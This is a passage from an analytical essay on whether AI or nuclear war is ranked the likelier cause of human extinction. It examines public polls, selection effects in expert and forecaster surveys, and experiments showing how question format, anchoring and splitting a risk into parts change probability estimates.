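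This rise may be due in good part to which items the survey listed. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the AI item was about machines replacing people at work, which frightened 49.2% of Americans. It ranked below a world war (55.3%), Russia using nuclear weapons (53.7%) and biological warfare (52.3%), but above climate change where the respondent lives (41.5%). In 2026 the fear of AI replacing workers ranked just behind climate change. So the AI fear listed in both years seems to have lost ground to climate change, while AI reached the top ten through items about harm to politics and the economy.

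Polls that ask about AI alone give a mixed picture of the trend:

- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares American answers from 2023 with new ones from 2026. Concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.
- Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life at 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026.
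- Ipsos (2026) found in a survey of 30 countries that 66% of people thought an AI-based defense system could become a threat to humanity. This fear had grown sharply, but more people saw disinformation (77%) and hacking (76%) as real threats.

AI has clearly climbed among the public's general worries. It is much less clear whether AI has also caught up with nuclear war as an expected cause of extinction, because neither AXA nor Chapman asks about extinction. If YouGov asked Americans about its nine causes again, the answers would be far more useful here than those from another poll about AI alone.

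### Fear, probability and support for action

Polls that ask only about AI can find high levels of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Both polls followed public warnings about AI, and neither figure shows whether respondents worry more about nuclear war.

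As in AI Impacts' survey, answers about "concern" mix likelihood with severity. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* makes this point about YouGov's question. Someone who gives AI a one in a million chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer "very concerned".

Naming a danger can also raise concern. Before YouGov's American poll mentioned any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event likelier than a broader one that includes it. Earlier questions in a poll do not always change the answers, though. A few days before, YouGov had asked 20,810 Americans about AI and extinction just after a question that mentioned "profound risks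 to society and humanity", and 46% were concerned in that poll too.

Even questions about likelihood do not yield probabilities, because "somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. A poll's percentages are shares of respondents, and ranking risks by those shares can give a different order from ranking them by average probability. Suppose 70% of respondents give nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity, 44% give AI a 60% chance, and all other answers are zero. Nuclear war leads the poll by 70% to 44%, but its average probability is 7%, compared with about 26% for AI. Nothing suggests that Americans answer this way, but YouGov's figures alone do not rule it out.

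We also can't check whether the public is calibrated on extinction, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Polls are better evidence of which dangers come to mind and what people want governments to do about them. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from AI, up from 27% in 2016. About as many wanted plans for meteorites (62%), and many more wanted them for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

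The Americans who want such standards may have different dangers in mind. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Ord's main concern, an AI system that seizes control, is closer to the second.

Support for preparing for a risk can also grow with little change in how many people expect it to end humanity. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of Britons who wanted contingency plans for a pandemic rose by 11 points to 84%, while the share who chose pandemics as a likely cause of extinction barely changed.

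## Who is asked, who replies and who declines to give a number

The public usually names nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction. AI comes first mainly in rankings by people who study existential risk, and critics suspect that this is because of who makes those rankings. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways related to the answer.

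The opinions a survey records can depend on who pays for it, whom the organizers invite, who replies and who refuses to give a probability. Organizers can also expose respondents to another group's opinions by quoting earlier estimates, as the tournament's question documents did with Ord's 10%.

### Funding and recruitment

Grace and colleagues disclose that Open Philanthropy paid for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Open Philanthropy's staff were also among the insiders invited to the 2020 and 2021 surveys. The FTX Foundation asked Samotsvety for its forecasts. Such funders influence which questions researchers ask. AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers about extinction through AI, but not through any other cause.

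The evidence that funders or compilers determine the answers is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its tournament to study existential risk, but its superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a catastrophic risk. A better test would be for an organization with no ties to the field to ask experts to rank extinction risks. The World Economic Forum and AXA survey experts but don't ask about extinction, and YouGov's extinction questions go to the public.

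Critics have stronger evidence on recruitment. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 42% of the tournament's experts (roughly 34 of 80) had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters (roughly eight of 89). Going to one meetup doesn't make someone a follower, but a random sample of virologists or nuclear analysts would surely include far fewer people who had been to one. The institute warns that the experts who signed up do not represent their fields. However, this would affect the ranking only if the AI experts had closer ties to the movement than the nuclear experts did, and the 42% doesn't show whether they did because it combines experts on every risk.

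The experts also dropped out far more often than the superforecasters (51% against 19%). A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the case for AI risk. That may be true of those who signed up. But the AI experts' median estimate for extinction halved during the tournament, which would be surprising if mainly the unworried ones had left.

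### Who answers surveys about AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then to estimate the chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean chance of catastrophe |
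|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

Groups with higher response rates gave higher estimates. The mean for all respondents was 18%, but participants in the general intelligence conferences were only 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who replied. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the mean to about 12%.

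The response rates may have differed for reasons other than worry about AI. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was writing to them, while the Greek researchers received a request through a mailing list. The philosophy conference also attracted many skeptics of rapid AI progress, yet its participants gave a mean of 18%. Whatever their cause, the differences in response rates raised the overall average.

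Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the majority who had not answered their survey thought. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did, and their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did. But with a response rate of 11%, the check had the same weakness as the survey, and it compared only expected arrival dates, not estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

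Later surveys of AI researchers had lower response rates. The rate was 21% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 20% in the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and about 10% in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The 2025 study, which surveyed 111 experts, lists as a limitation that people already interested in AI safety were more willing to reply. All four rates are normal for the method. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicts about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

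A normal response rate can still leave a lot of room for error. In 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, the share among everyone contacted would be only 6% to 8%. Such an extreme difference between the two groups is implausible, but the response rate alone cannot rule it out.

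AI Impacts took several precautions. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organizers offered $50 and sent at least four reminders. They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents:

- People working in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher.
- Women were 66% as likely.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.
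- People in Asia were 84% as likely.

More replies from industry would probably not have changed the result, since respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia might have raised it. The 2016 survey found only small differences between respondents and non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In the 2019 survey, respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and more often worked in academia.

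A researcher's prior interest in the subject, however, is more informative than a citation count, which doesn't show what that person thinks about extinction. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists cannot have supplied most of the answers. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Giving them more weight would therefore barely change the median, unless they too were more worried than similar people who did not reply.

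### How much selection can change a ranking

In a hypothetical field, 10% of people put the risk from AI at 20%, the other 90% put it at 0.1%, and everyone puts the risk from nuclear war at 0.5%. If a share c of the field is concerned about AI, and these people are k times as likely to reply as the others, they will make up ck/(ck + 1 − c) of the replies. With c at 0.1 and k at 5, that is 0.5/1.4, or 36%.

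| How likely the concerned are to reply | Their share of replies | Mean for AI | Median for AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as the others | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 times as likely | 36% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 times as likely | 53% | 10.6% | 20% | 0.5% |

The others outnumber the concerned nine to one, so the median stays at 0.1% until the concerned are more than nine times as likely to reply, and then it jumps to 20%. The mean rises steadily as their relative reply rate does, but AI would still lead by that measure, by 2.1% to 0.5%, if everyone replied.

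When concerned people are rarer, differences in who replies can reverse the order of the means. If concerned people were 1% of the field, AI's mean would be 0.3% with full participation, below nuclear war's. If they were five times as likely as others to reply, they would make up about 5% of the replies, and AI's mean would be about 1.1%, twice the figure for nuclear war.

Small biases in who is invited, who replies and who states a number can multiply into a ninefold bias. If concerned people are 2.1 times as likely as others to get through each of these stages, they are about 9.3 times as likely to end up in the results, which is enough to change the median.

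Real medians can also shift more easily than the one in this model, because real opinions don't fall into two camps. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less. Suppose experts above that level were three times as likely to take part as those at or below it. The two groups would then be equally large in the field as a whole, and its median would be about 0.25% instead of 3%, less than half the 0.55% that nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons. A threefold bias in who took part among AI experts could therefore put nuclear weapons above AI in the specialists' ranking of extinction risks, provided there was no similar bias among the nuclear experts.

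### People who reject the question

Some people decline because they object to being asked for a probability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Dreyfus considered talk of imminent superintelligence misguided, so he would presumably have given a low number.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for a different reason. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability either from the record of similar events or from a reliable theory, and that neither exists for extinction through AI. They accept estimates for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. Someone who agreed with them could fill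 in the asteroid row of Ord's table and leave the AI row blank, so the average for AI would come only from people willing to estimate it.

Counting such a blank as zero would be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published figures for AI are too high, but they mainly argue that no figure, however low, has an adequate basis. The fairest treatment is to report how many people declined and why. Few surveys can do this, because someone who rejects the exercise usually never opens the questionnaire. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace and colleagues required an answer to only one question, on the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, so anyone who thought it meaningless had to answer it anyway or abandon the survey.

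That question, like Müller and Bostrom's, also told respondents to assume that such machines would exist. This removes a skeptic's main reason for giving a low figure. Someone who thinks the machines have a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, contributes 20% to the average although their overall estimate is 2%. The assumption doesn't seem to have mattered much in 2023, however, since the median was the same when AI Impacts asked about extinction through AI without it.

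### Worry as a result of study

Even if worried people do reply more often, excluding them might make the estimate worse by removing people who are worried because they have studied the subject.

The 2023 survey is consistent with this defense but cannot confirm it. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned.

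They also report a much larger but less reliable gap. By their count, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the same paper reports a median of 5% for this outcome in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%.

The same puzzle arises in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working on artificial general intelligence expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. People who expect it soon have more reason to enter that subfield, but working in it may also help them understand the technology better. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* adds that people tend to be overoptimistic about their own projects.

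AI Impacts suggests that selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups. The same reasoning gives a rough limit on selection bias in the tournament. If selection explained the whole gap between AI experts and superforecasters, the superforecasters' lower extinction estimates would be the better ones, and they still rank AI above nuclear weapons. The limit fails if superforecasters are themselves biased.

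### An audience before and after an argument

A small survey at Harvard shows how different a self-selected group can be before anyone tries to persuade it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares discuss the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the president of MIRI and a co-author of the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

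About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after. They chose from probability ranges for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares calculated means from the midpoint of each range.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Range containing the median | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

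Before the talk, the median was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a question with nearly the same wording. In the Harvard version, people had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain some of the difference. By comparison, an hour of argument raised the mean by only about six percentage points.

Answers to the priority question also suggest strong selection among the attendees. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The three groups differ in more than their interest in AI, and only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates. The statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so agreeing with it does not mean ranking AI above either.

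The results give only weak support to the idea that study leads to worry. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly different estimates from people who knew little about them. Afterward, those with less prior knowledge tended to give the higher figures:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
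| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' result comes from two people who lowered their answers, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have heard a persuasive speaker and felt some pressure to agree. The matched results also leave out 40 people who answered only the first survey, nearly a third of those who took it. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high.

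### How to separate the explanations

The most direct way to test for selection would be to ask graduate students in computer science to estimate several extinction risks before they choose a field, then ask them again every few years. If the students who went into AI safety had given higher AI figures from the start, selection would explain their views. If their estimates rose only after they entered the field, the work or the people in it would be responsible.

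People who join the AI safety community might come to share its estimates because they learn from the evidence or because they adopt their colleagues' opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the community as somewhat insular and say that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. To test this, researchers could pay outsiders to study the arguments for several months. If the outsiders ended up with estimates close to the insiders', conformity would be a poor explanation for the insiders' views.

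The tournament came close to such an experiment, and its result favors the skeptics. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell slightly during months of debate with AI experts. But some participants complained that the discussions were shallow, so a fairer trial would concentrate on fewer questions. Its organizers should also pay some people to develop the best case against AI risk. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else, so the arguments for AI risk may receive far more effort than the replies.

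A small survey with a high response rate would be better than a huge one with a low rate. Paying $50 to each of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey would cost about $139,000. The same money would be enough to offer about $350 each to 400 researchers chosen at random. If 80% of them replied and 40% of the replies gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, the share in the full sample would have to lie between 32% and 52%, whatever the nonrespondents thought. With a 15% response rate and the same split among the replies, it could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Sampling error would add five or six percentage points of uncertainty to the smaller survey, much less than the higher response rate would remove.

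### Superforecasters and specialists in other fields

The inclusion of people with ties to effective altruism can hardly explain why superforecasters as a group rank AI as the top extinction risk. Even if the eight or so who had attended an effective altruism meetup also gave the eight highest figures for AI, removing them would move the median only from the 45th-lowest of 89 answers to the 41st. The median for AI would have to fall by a factor of five to lose its lead over nuclear weapons, which a shift of four places is unlikely to cause.

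Meetup attendance is only a rough measure of ties to the community, though. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting overlaps strongly with effective altruism and that worry about AI may lead people to take up forecasting. Samotsvety, which has close ties to the movement, gave a far higher probability for an AI takeover than the superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe. These are different outcomes, but the gap is large enough that it is risky to treat all skilled forecasters as equally detached.

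Choosing forecasters for their accuracy also doesn't remove those who overrate rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. This habit could make all the superforecasters' figures too high, but it would raise the smallest ones most, so it would shrink AI's lead over less likely risks rather than create it.

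Specialists in other fields may also have chosen their work because they were already worried about the risk. People who fear nuclear war, for example, have more reason than others to go into arms control. In the tournament, nuclear experts gave higher probabilities of nuclear extinction than superforecasters did, by almost the same factor as AI experts did for extinction from AI. If this self-selection explains both gaps, it makes both risks look larger without changing their order.

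The comparison depends on which AI specialists are included. AI safety researchers resemble arms control experts in that many chose their work because they thought the danger was serious. Most machine learning researchers chose to build the technology, and Kestin and Soares point out that this selection could bias their estimates downward. The machine learning researchers' 5% could therefore be too low, even if the figures from AI safety researchers are too high.

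## Experiments on how the question is asked

The same people can give very different probabilities for the same event depending on the elicitation format, the form in which researchers ask for the number. The Forecasting Research Institute saw this after it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

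In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. The examples included the 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median after the examples, as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
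|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the first format, the graduates seem about five times as worried as the tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimates were 1% for extinction from any cause and 0.38% for extinction from AI. In the second format, the graduates' estimates are more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'. It is hard to treat either set of estimates as the graduates' considered beliefs. In the second set, for example, the chance of extinction from any cause is 1 in 15 million, which is 15 times lower than Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone.

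### The missing nuclear figure

Mandel's paper doesn't compare the graduates' answers about AI with their answers about another source of risk, which is needed to tell whether the ranking survived the change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 478 members of the public sample gave nuclear weapons a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. This equaled the median for AI when answers were given in percentages. The two also tied at 1% for 2050, but for 2030 nuclear weapons were far ahead, at 1% against 0.001% for AI.

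The institute's account of the follow-up gives no "1 in X" median for nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show whether the tie held. The only hint is that AI's median was 40% of the median for any cause in the first format and 50% in the second. If the two medians in the second format could be treated as one person's probabilities, all other causes together would total 1 in 30 million, the same as AI, and AI would rank at least joint first. But medians of separate questions don't have to add up, so nuclear weapons could still have ranked higher.

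The follow-up shows that AI's share of the total can stay roughly the same while both the AI figure and the total fall by a factor of more than half a million.

### The format or the examples?

The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples before it at once, and either change could have lowered the estimates. People usually see "1 in X" used for lotteries and lightning, and percentages for elections and weather, so the form alone may suggest a smaller number. The examples may have a similar effect, because someone who has just read about a 1 in 10 million chance may feel that an answer of that size is normal.

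Separating the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples would take four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X". Within each pair, one group would see very unlikely examples and the other everyday ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. In percentages, the lightning example would be about 0.0003%.

Research on other subjects gives some idea of how the answer format alone affects estimates. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that people's estimates were lower on average and varied more when given as frequencies than as percentages. Among members of the public, 54% of those who answered in frequencies took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, compared with 18% of those who answered in percentages.

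Other experiments have studied how people interpret probabilities rather than how they state them. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, told 975 people about the risk of catching a disease on a trip abroad. Some read that the risk of malaria in Kenya was 1 in 13, and others read the equivalent, 7 in 91. People judged the "1 in X" version to be higher. If 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming, someone who wants to express mild concern may choose 1 in 100,000, so this result fits the direction of the follow-up. But the effect was modest. It was clear when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but statistically significant in only one of the four experiments with numerical scales.

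Other information can also outweigh the format. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes a survey in which 700 people rated risks of dying that ranged from 0.1% to 20%. With no other information, they rated a risk higher when it appeared as a number out of 1,000 than as a percentage. The difference shrank when the researchers added the risks of people of various ages, and mostly disappeared when they described the patient. When the researchers deliberately paired descriptions with numbers that didn't fit them, people rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions higher than a 20% risk for a healthy man of 30.

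The description reversed the ranking despite a 200-fold difference in probability. Questions about existential risk also include descriptions. If the description of AI is longer or more vivid than the description of pandemics, the order of the answers may partly reflect how the descriptions are written.

### Four ways to ask how deadly a disease is

An older experiment is more relevant to ranking because its participants judged many dangers in each format. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people in four formats how often various illnesses and accidents kill those affected. The dangers were ordered similarly in all four, but the absolute estimates differed enormously.

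In the first of their two experiments, 158 people judged 20 conditions. Each person used one of these formats:

- For every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
- Last year 80 million people had influenza. How many died of it?
- For each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- In a normal year 5,000 people die of influenza. How many have it and survive?

The researchers converted every answer into deaths per 100,000 people affected. They averaged these figures with a geometric mean to limit the influence of very high ones.

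| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
| Stroke | 11,011 | 4,648 | 181 | 24,758 | 11,765 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Car accident | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |
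| **Ranked first of 20** | Heart attack | Cancer | Tuberculosis | Heart attack | Cancer |

The 20 conditions came out in a similar order in every format, with a rank correlation between any two formats of 0.72 to 0.83 (1 would mean identical orders). But three different conditions took first place. Tuberculosis ranked first in the third format, with 188 deaths per 100,000, barely ahead of stroke. A high correlation between two whole lists is therefore weak evidence that they agree on which item comes first, especially when the top few are close.

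The margins varied even more. Cancer ranked above influenza in every format, but the estimates ranged from 6 to about 1,700 times as deadly, compared with an official figure of about 6,000. A format can therefore produce the right order for two risks but a useless estimate of the gap between them.

The third format is nearly the same as "1 in X", since 99 survivors for each death means a risk of 1 in 100. It produced the lowest estimates, as "1 in X" did in the institute's follow-up, and the least agreement between respondents. Its estimates were about 11 times lower than those from the first format for a typical condition, and 200 times lower for car accidents. Neither the first nor the third format came with extra facts about the condition, so the difference is a fairly clean measure of how much the answer format affects estimates.

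It is also far short of 600,000. The low-probability examples probably caused much of the fall in the institute's survey. But extinction is also a harder subject than influenza. Most people know something about how often patients recover from influenza, which limits how much the question format can change their answers.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with ten of the conditions and about 150 new people, they found the same pattern. They considered two explanations. People may have a single set of beliefs about how deadly things are and make errors in converting it into the requested form, in which case a better format would reveal what they think about extinction through AI. Or they may have several loosely connected sets, one about deaths and another about survivors, and draw on a different one for each question, in which case they may have no single number for that risk.

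### Two reference figures, two winners

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how seeing different numbers first affects people's answers. They recruited 74 people through a campus newspaper in Oregon and asked them how many Americans died a year from each of 41 causes. They first told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. After removing four people with extreme answers, the researchers had 39 in the first group and 31 in the second.

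The group with the larger reference figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The researchers suggest that this was anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it. A 50-fold difference between the reference figures roughly doubled the typical estimate. The two groups' averages still had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, yet they disagreed about first place:

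| Cause of death | Estimate, told of 50,000 car deaths | Estimate, told of 1,000 electrocutions | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 86,537 | 91,285 | 112,750 |
| All disease | 80,779 | 97,701 | 1,740,450 |
| Stroke | 10,668 | 4,737 | 209,100 |
| Lung cancer | 9,723 | 9,806 | 75,850 |
| Homicide | 8,441 | 3,691 | 18,860 |

The first group ranked accidents above disease, and the second group reversed the order. Both gaps are small, and chance could explain the reversal. But disease killed 15 times as many people as accidents, so neither group came close to the true ratio. The two groups also ranked stroke and lung cancer in opposite orders.

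People made some of the same ranking mistakes whichever reference figure they were given. Both groups thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. The researchers traced such errors to how often people hear about an event and how easily they remember or imagine it. In the newspaper coverage they counted, homicide appeared 278 times and stroke 12 times. AI has had heavy news coverage since 2022, so the same kind of error could raise its rank in every question format, and a ranking that stays the same across formats may still be wrong.

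In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues also asked for comparisons instead of absolute numbers. They showed people pairs of causes of death and asked which killed more people and how many times more. On average, students chose correctly for 71% of the pairs and members of the League of Women Voters for 77%. The ratios they gave had correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 with the ratios implied by the two groups' direct estimates. Researchers who only want to know whether people think AI is more dangerous than nuclear war could ask that directly, without having to choose between percentages and "1 in X".

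### When a format can change the order

Suppose a question format distorts every probability p into f(p), where f is strictly increasing, so a higher p always gives a higher f(p). Someone who thinks AI is a more likely risk than nuclear war will still give AI the higher number. If everyone has the same f, the order of the medians will not change either, because the person in the middle for each risk stays in the middle.

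The question format can change which risk has the higher ordinary mean, even if nobody changes their mind. If three people put AI at 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%, and all three put nuclear war at 2%, AI has the higher mean, 3.4% to 2%. If the format then led everyone to report the square root of their probability, which raises small probabilities by the largest factor, the answers for AI would become 3.2%, 3.2% and 31.6%, with a mean of 12.6%. Those for nuclear war would all become 14.1%, giving it the higher mean. Nuclear war has the higher median in both cases.

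The protection for medians also fails if the format affects people differently. In this example, B divides both answers by ten in the new format, C multiplies both by ten, and A changes nothing:

| | AI, old format | Nuclear war, old format | AI, new format | Nuclear war, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| **Median** | 2% | 3% | 5% | 4% |

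Each person orders the two risks as before, but AI now ranks first by the median. This could happen in practice. The low agreement on survivors per death in the 1983 experiment suggests that people differ in how they handle an awkward format.

Rounding can turn a ranking into a tie. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.3% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war 0.05%, but regards 1% as the smallest sensible answer, will report 1% for both. That may be why the graduates' medians for the two risks tied for 2050 and 2100. If the superforecasters had rounded the same way, their 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons would also have tied, despite a fivefold difference.

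The worst case is a table that mixes answers given in different formats. Combining the graduates' percentage for AI (2%) with their "1 in X" answer for all causes (1 in 15 million) would make AI 300,000 times as likely to cause extinction as all causes together. That error is obvious, but a compiler could miss a smaller one of the same kind when taking the AI row from one survey and the nuclear row from another that used a different format.

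### Answer lists, fixed totals and earlier forecasts

Some surveys ask respondents to choose from a list of probabilities. One questionnaire about existential catastrophe from AI had 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Respondents might infer that low answers are more normal, or stop reading before the high ones. But everyone saw the same list, so the results cannot show how much it affected their answers.

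Long lists of small probabilities also help with ranking, because they let people separate 0.01% from 0.1%, which is harder with answers in words. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 about extinction from AI within ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely", the lowest answer. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 200 and someone who thought it was 1 in a billion could both have chosen it.

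Other questions require answers that add up to 100%. In 2023 AI Impacts had researchers divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the extremely bad outcome 9% on average. The survey also included separate questions about extinction or disempowerment, whose answers did not have to add up to 100%, and the means there were between 14% and 19%. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the answers to the first question. But the questions also described different outcomes, and the medians were much closer than the means.

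When respondents divide a fixed total among several sources of risk, the number of rows can affect their answers. A person with no opinion might divide 100% evenly, which gives AI 20% if it has one of five rows. If the organizers split AI into three rows and leave the other four alone, each row gets about 14% and AI's total rises to 43%.

Earlier forecasts may also act as anchors. The tournament's question documents quoted Ord's 10% for AI, and participants received other previous estimates where these existed. If they also saw Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, the anchor for AI was 100 times higher. If anchors affected these forecasts as strongly as the reference figures affected estimates in 1978, they would raise AI relative to nuclear weapons by a factor of about 2.3. Without them, the superforecasters' estimate for AI would be slightly more than twice their estimate for nuclear weapons, rather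 than five times as high.

This calculation is rough because the students in 1978 received a true statistic, while the superforecasters saw an opinion they could dismiss, and some did. Their final median for AI was one twenty-sixth of Ord's figure. Still, an organizer could easily test the effect by hiding earlier estimates from half the participants until they had made their first forecasts.

### How many rows, and which row

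Splitting a danger into parts can raise the total that people assign to it. In the 1978 experiment, the group with the larger reference figure estimated 47,523 deaths from cancer, 25,900 from heart disease and 10,668 from stroke. These add up to 84,091, more than the group's estimate of 80,779 for all disease. Averaging cannot have created the excess, because the estimates are geometric means, and a sum of geometric means never exceeds the geometric mean of the sums. At least one person must therefore have estimated more deaths from the three diseases together than from all disease.

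The other group's estimates for the same three diseases came to 70,012, well below its 97,701 for all disease, so the problem doesn't always appear in the averages. But it is a reason for care with any table that compares a single estimate for one danger with a sum of separate estimates for the parts of another. For example, adding up separate estimates for engineered pandemics, natural pandemics and laboratory accidents might give a higher total than asking a single question about pandemics.

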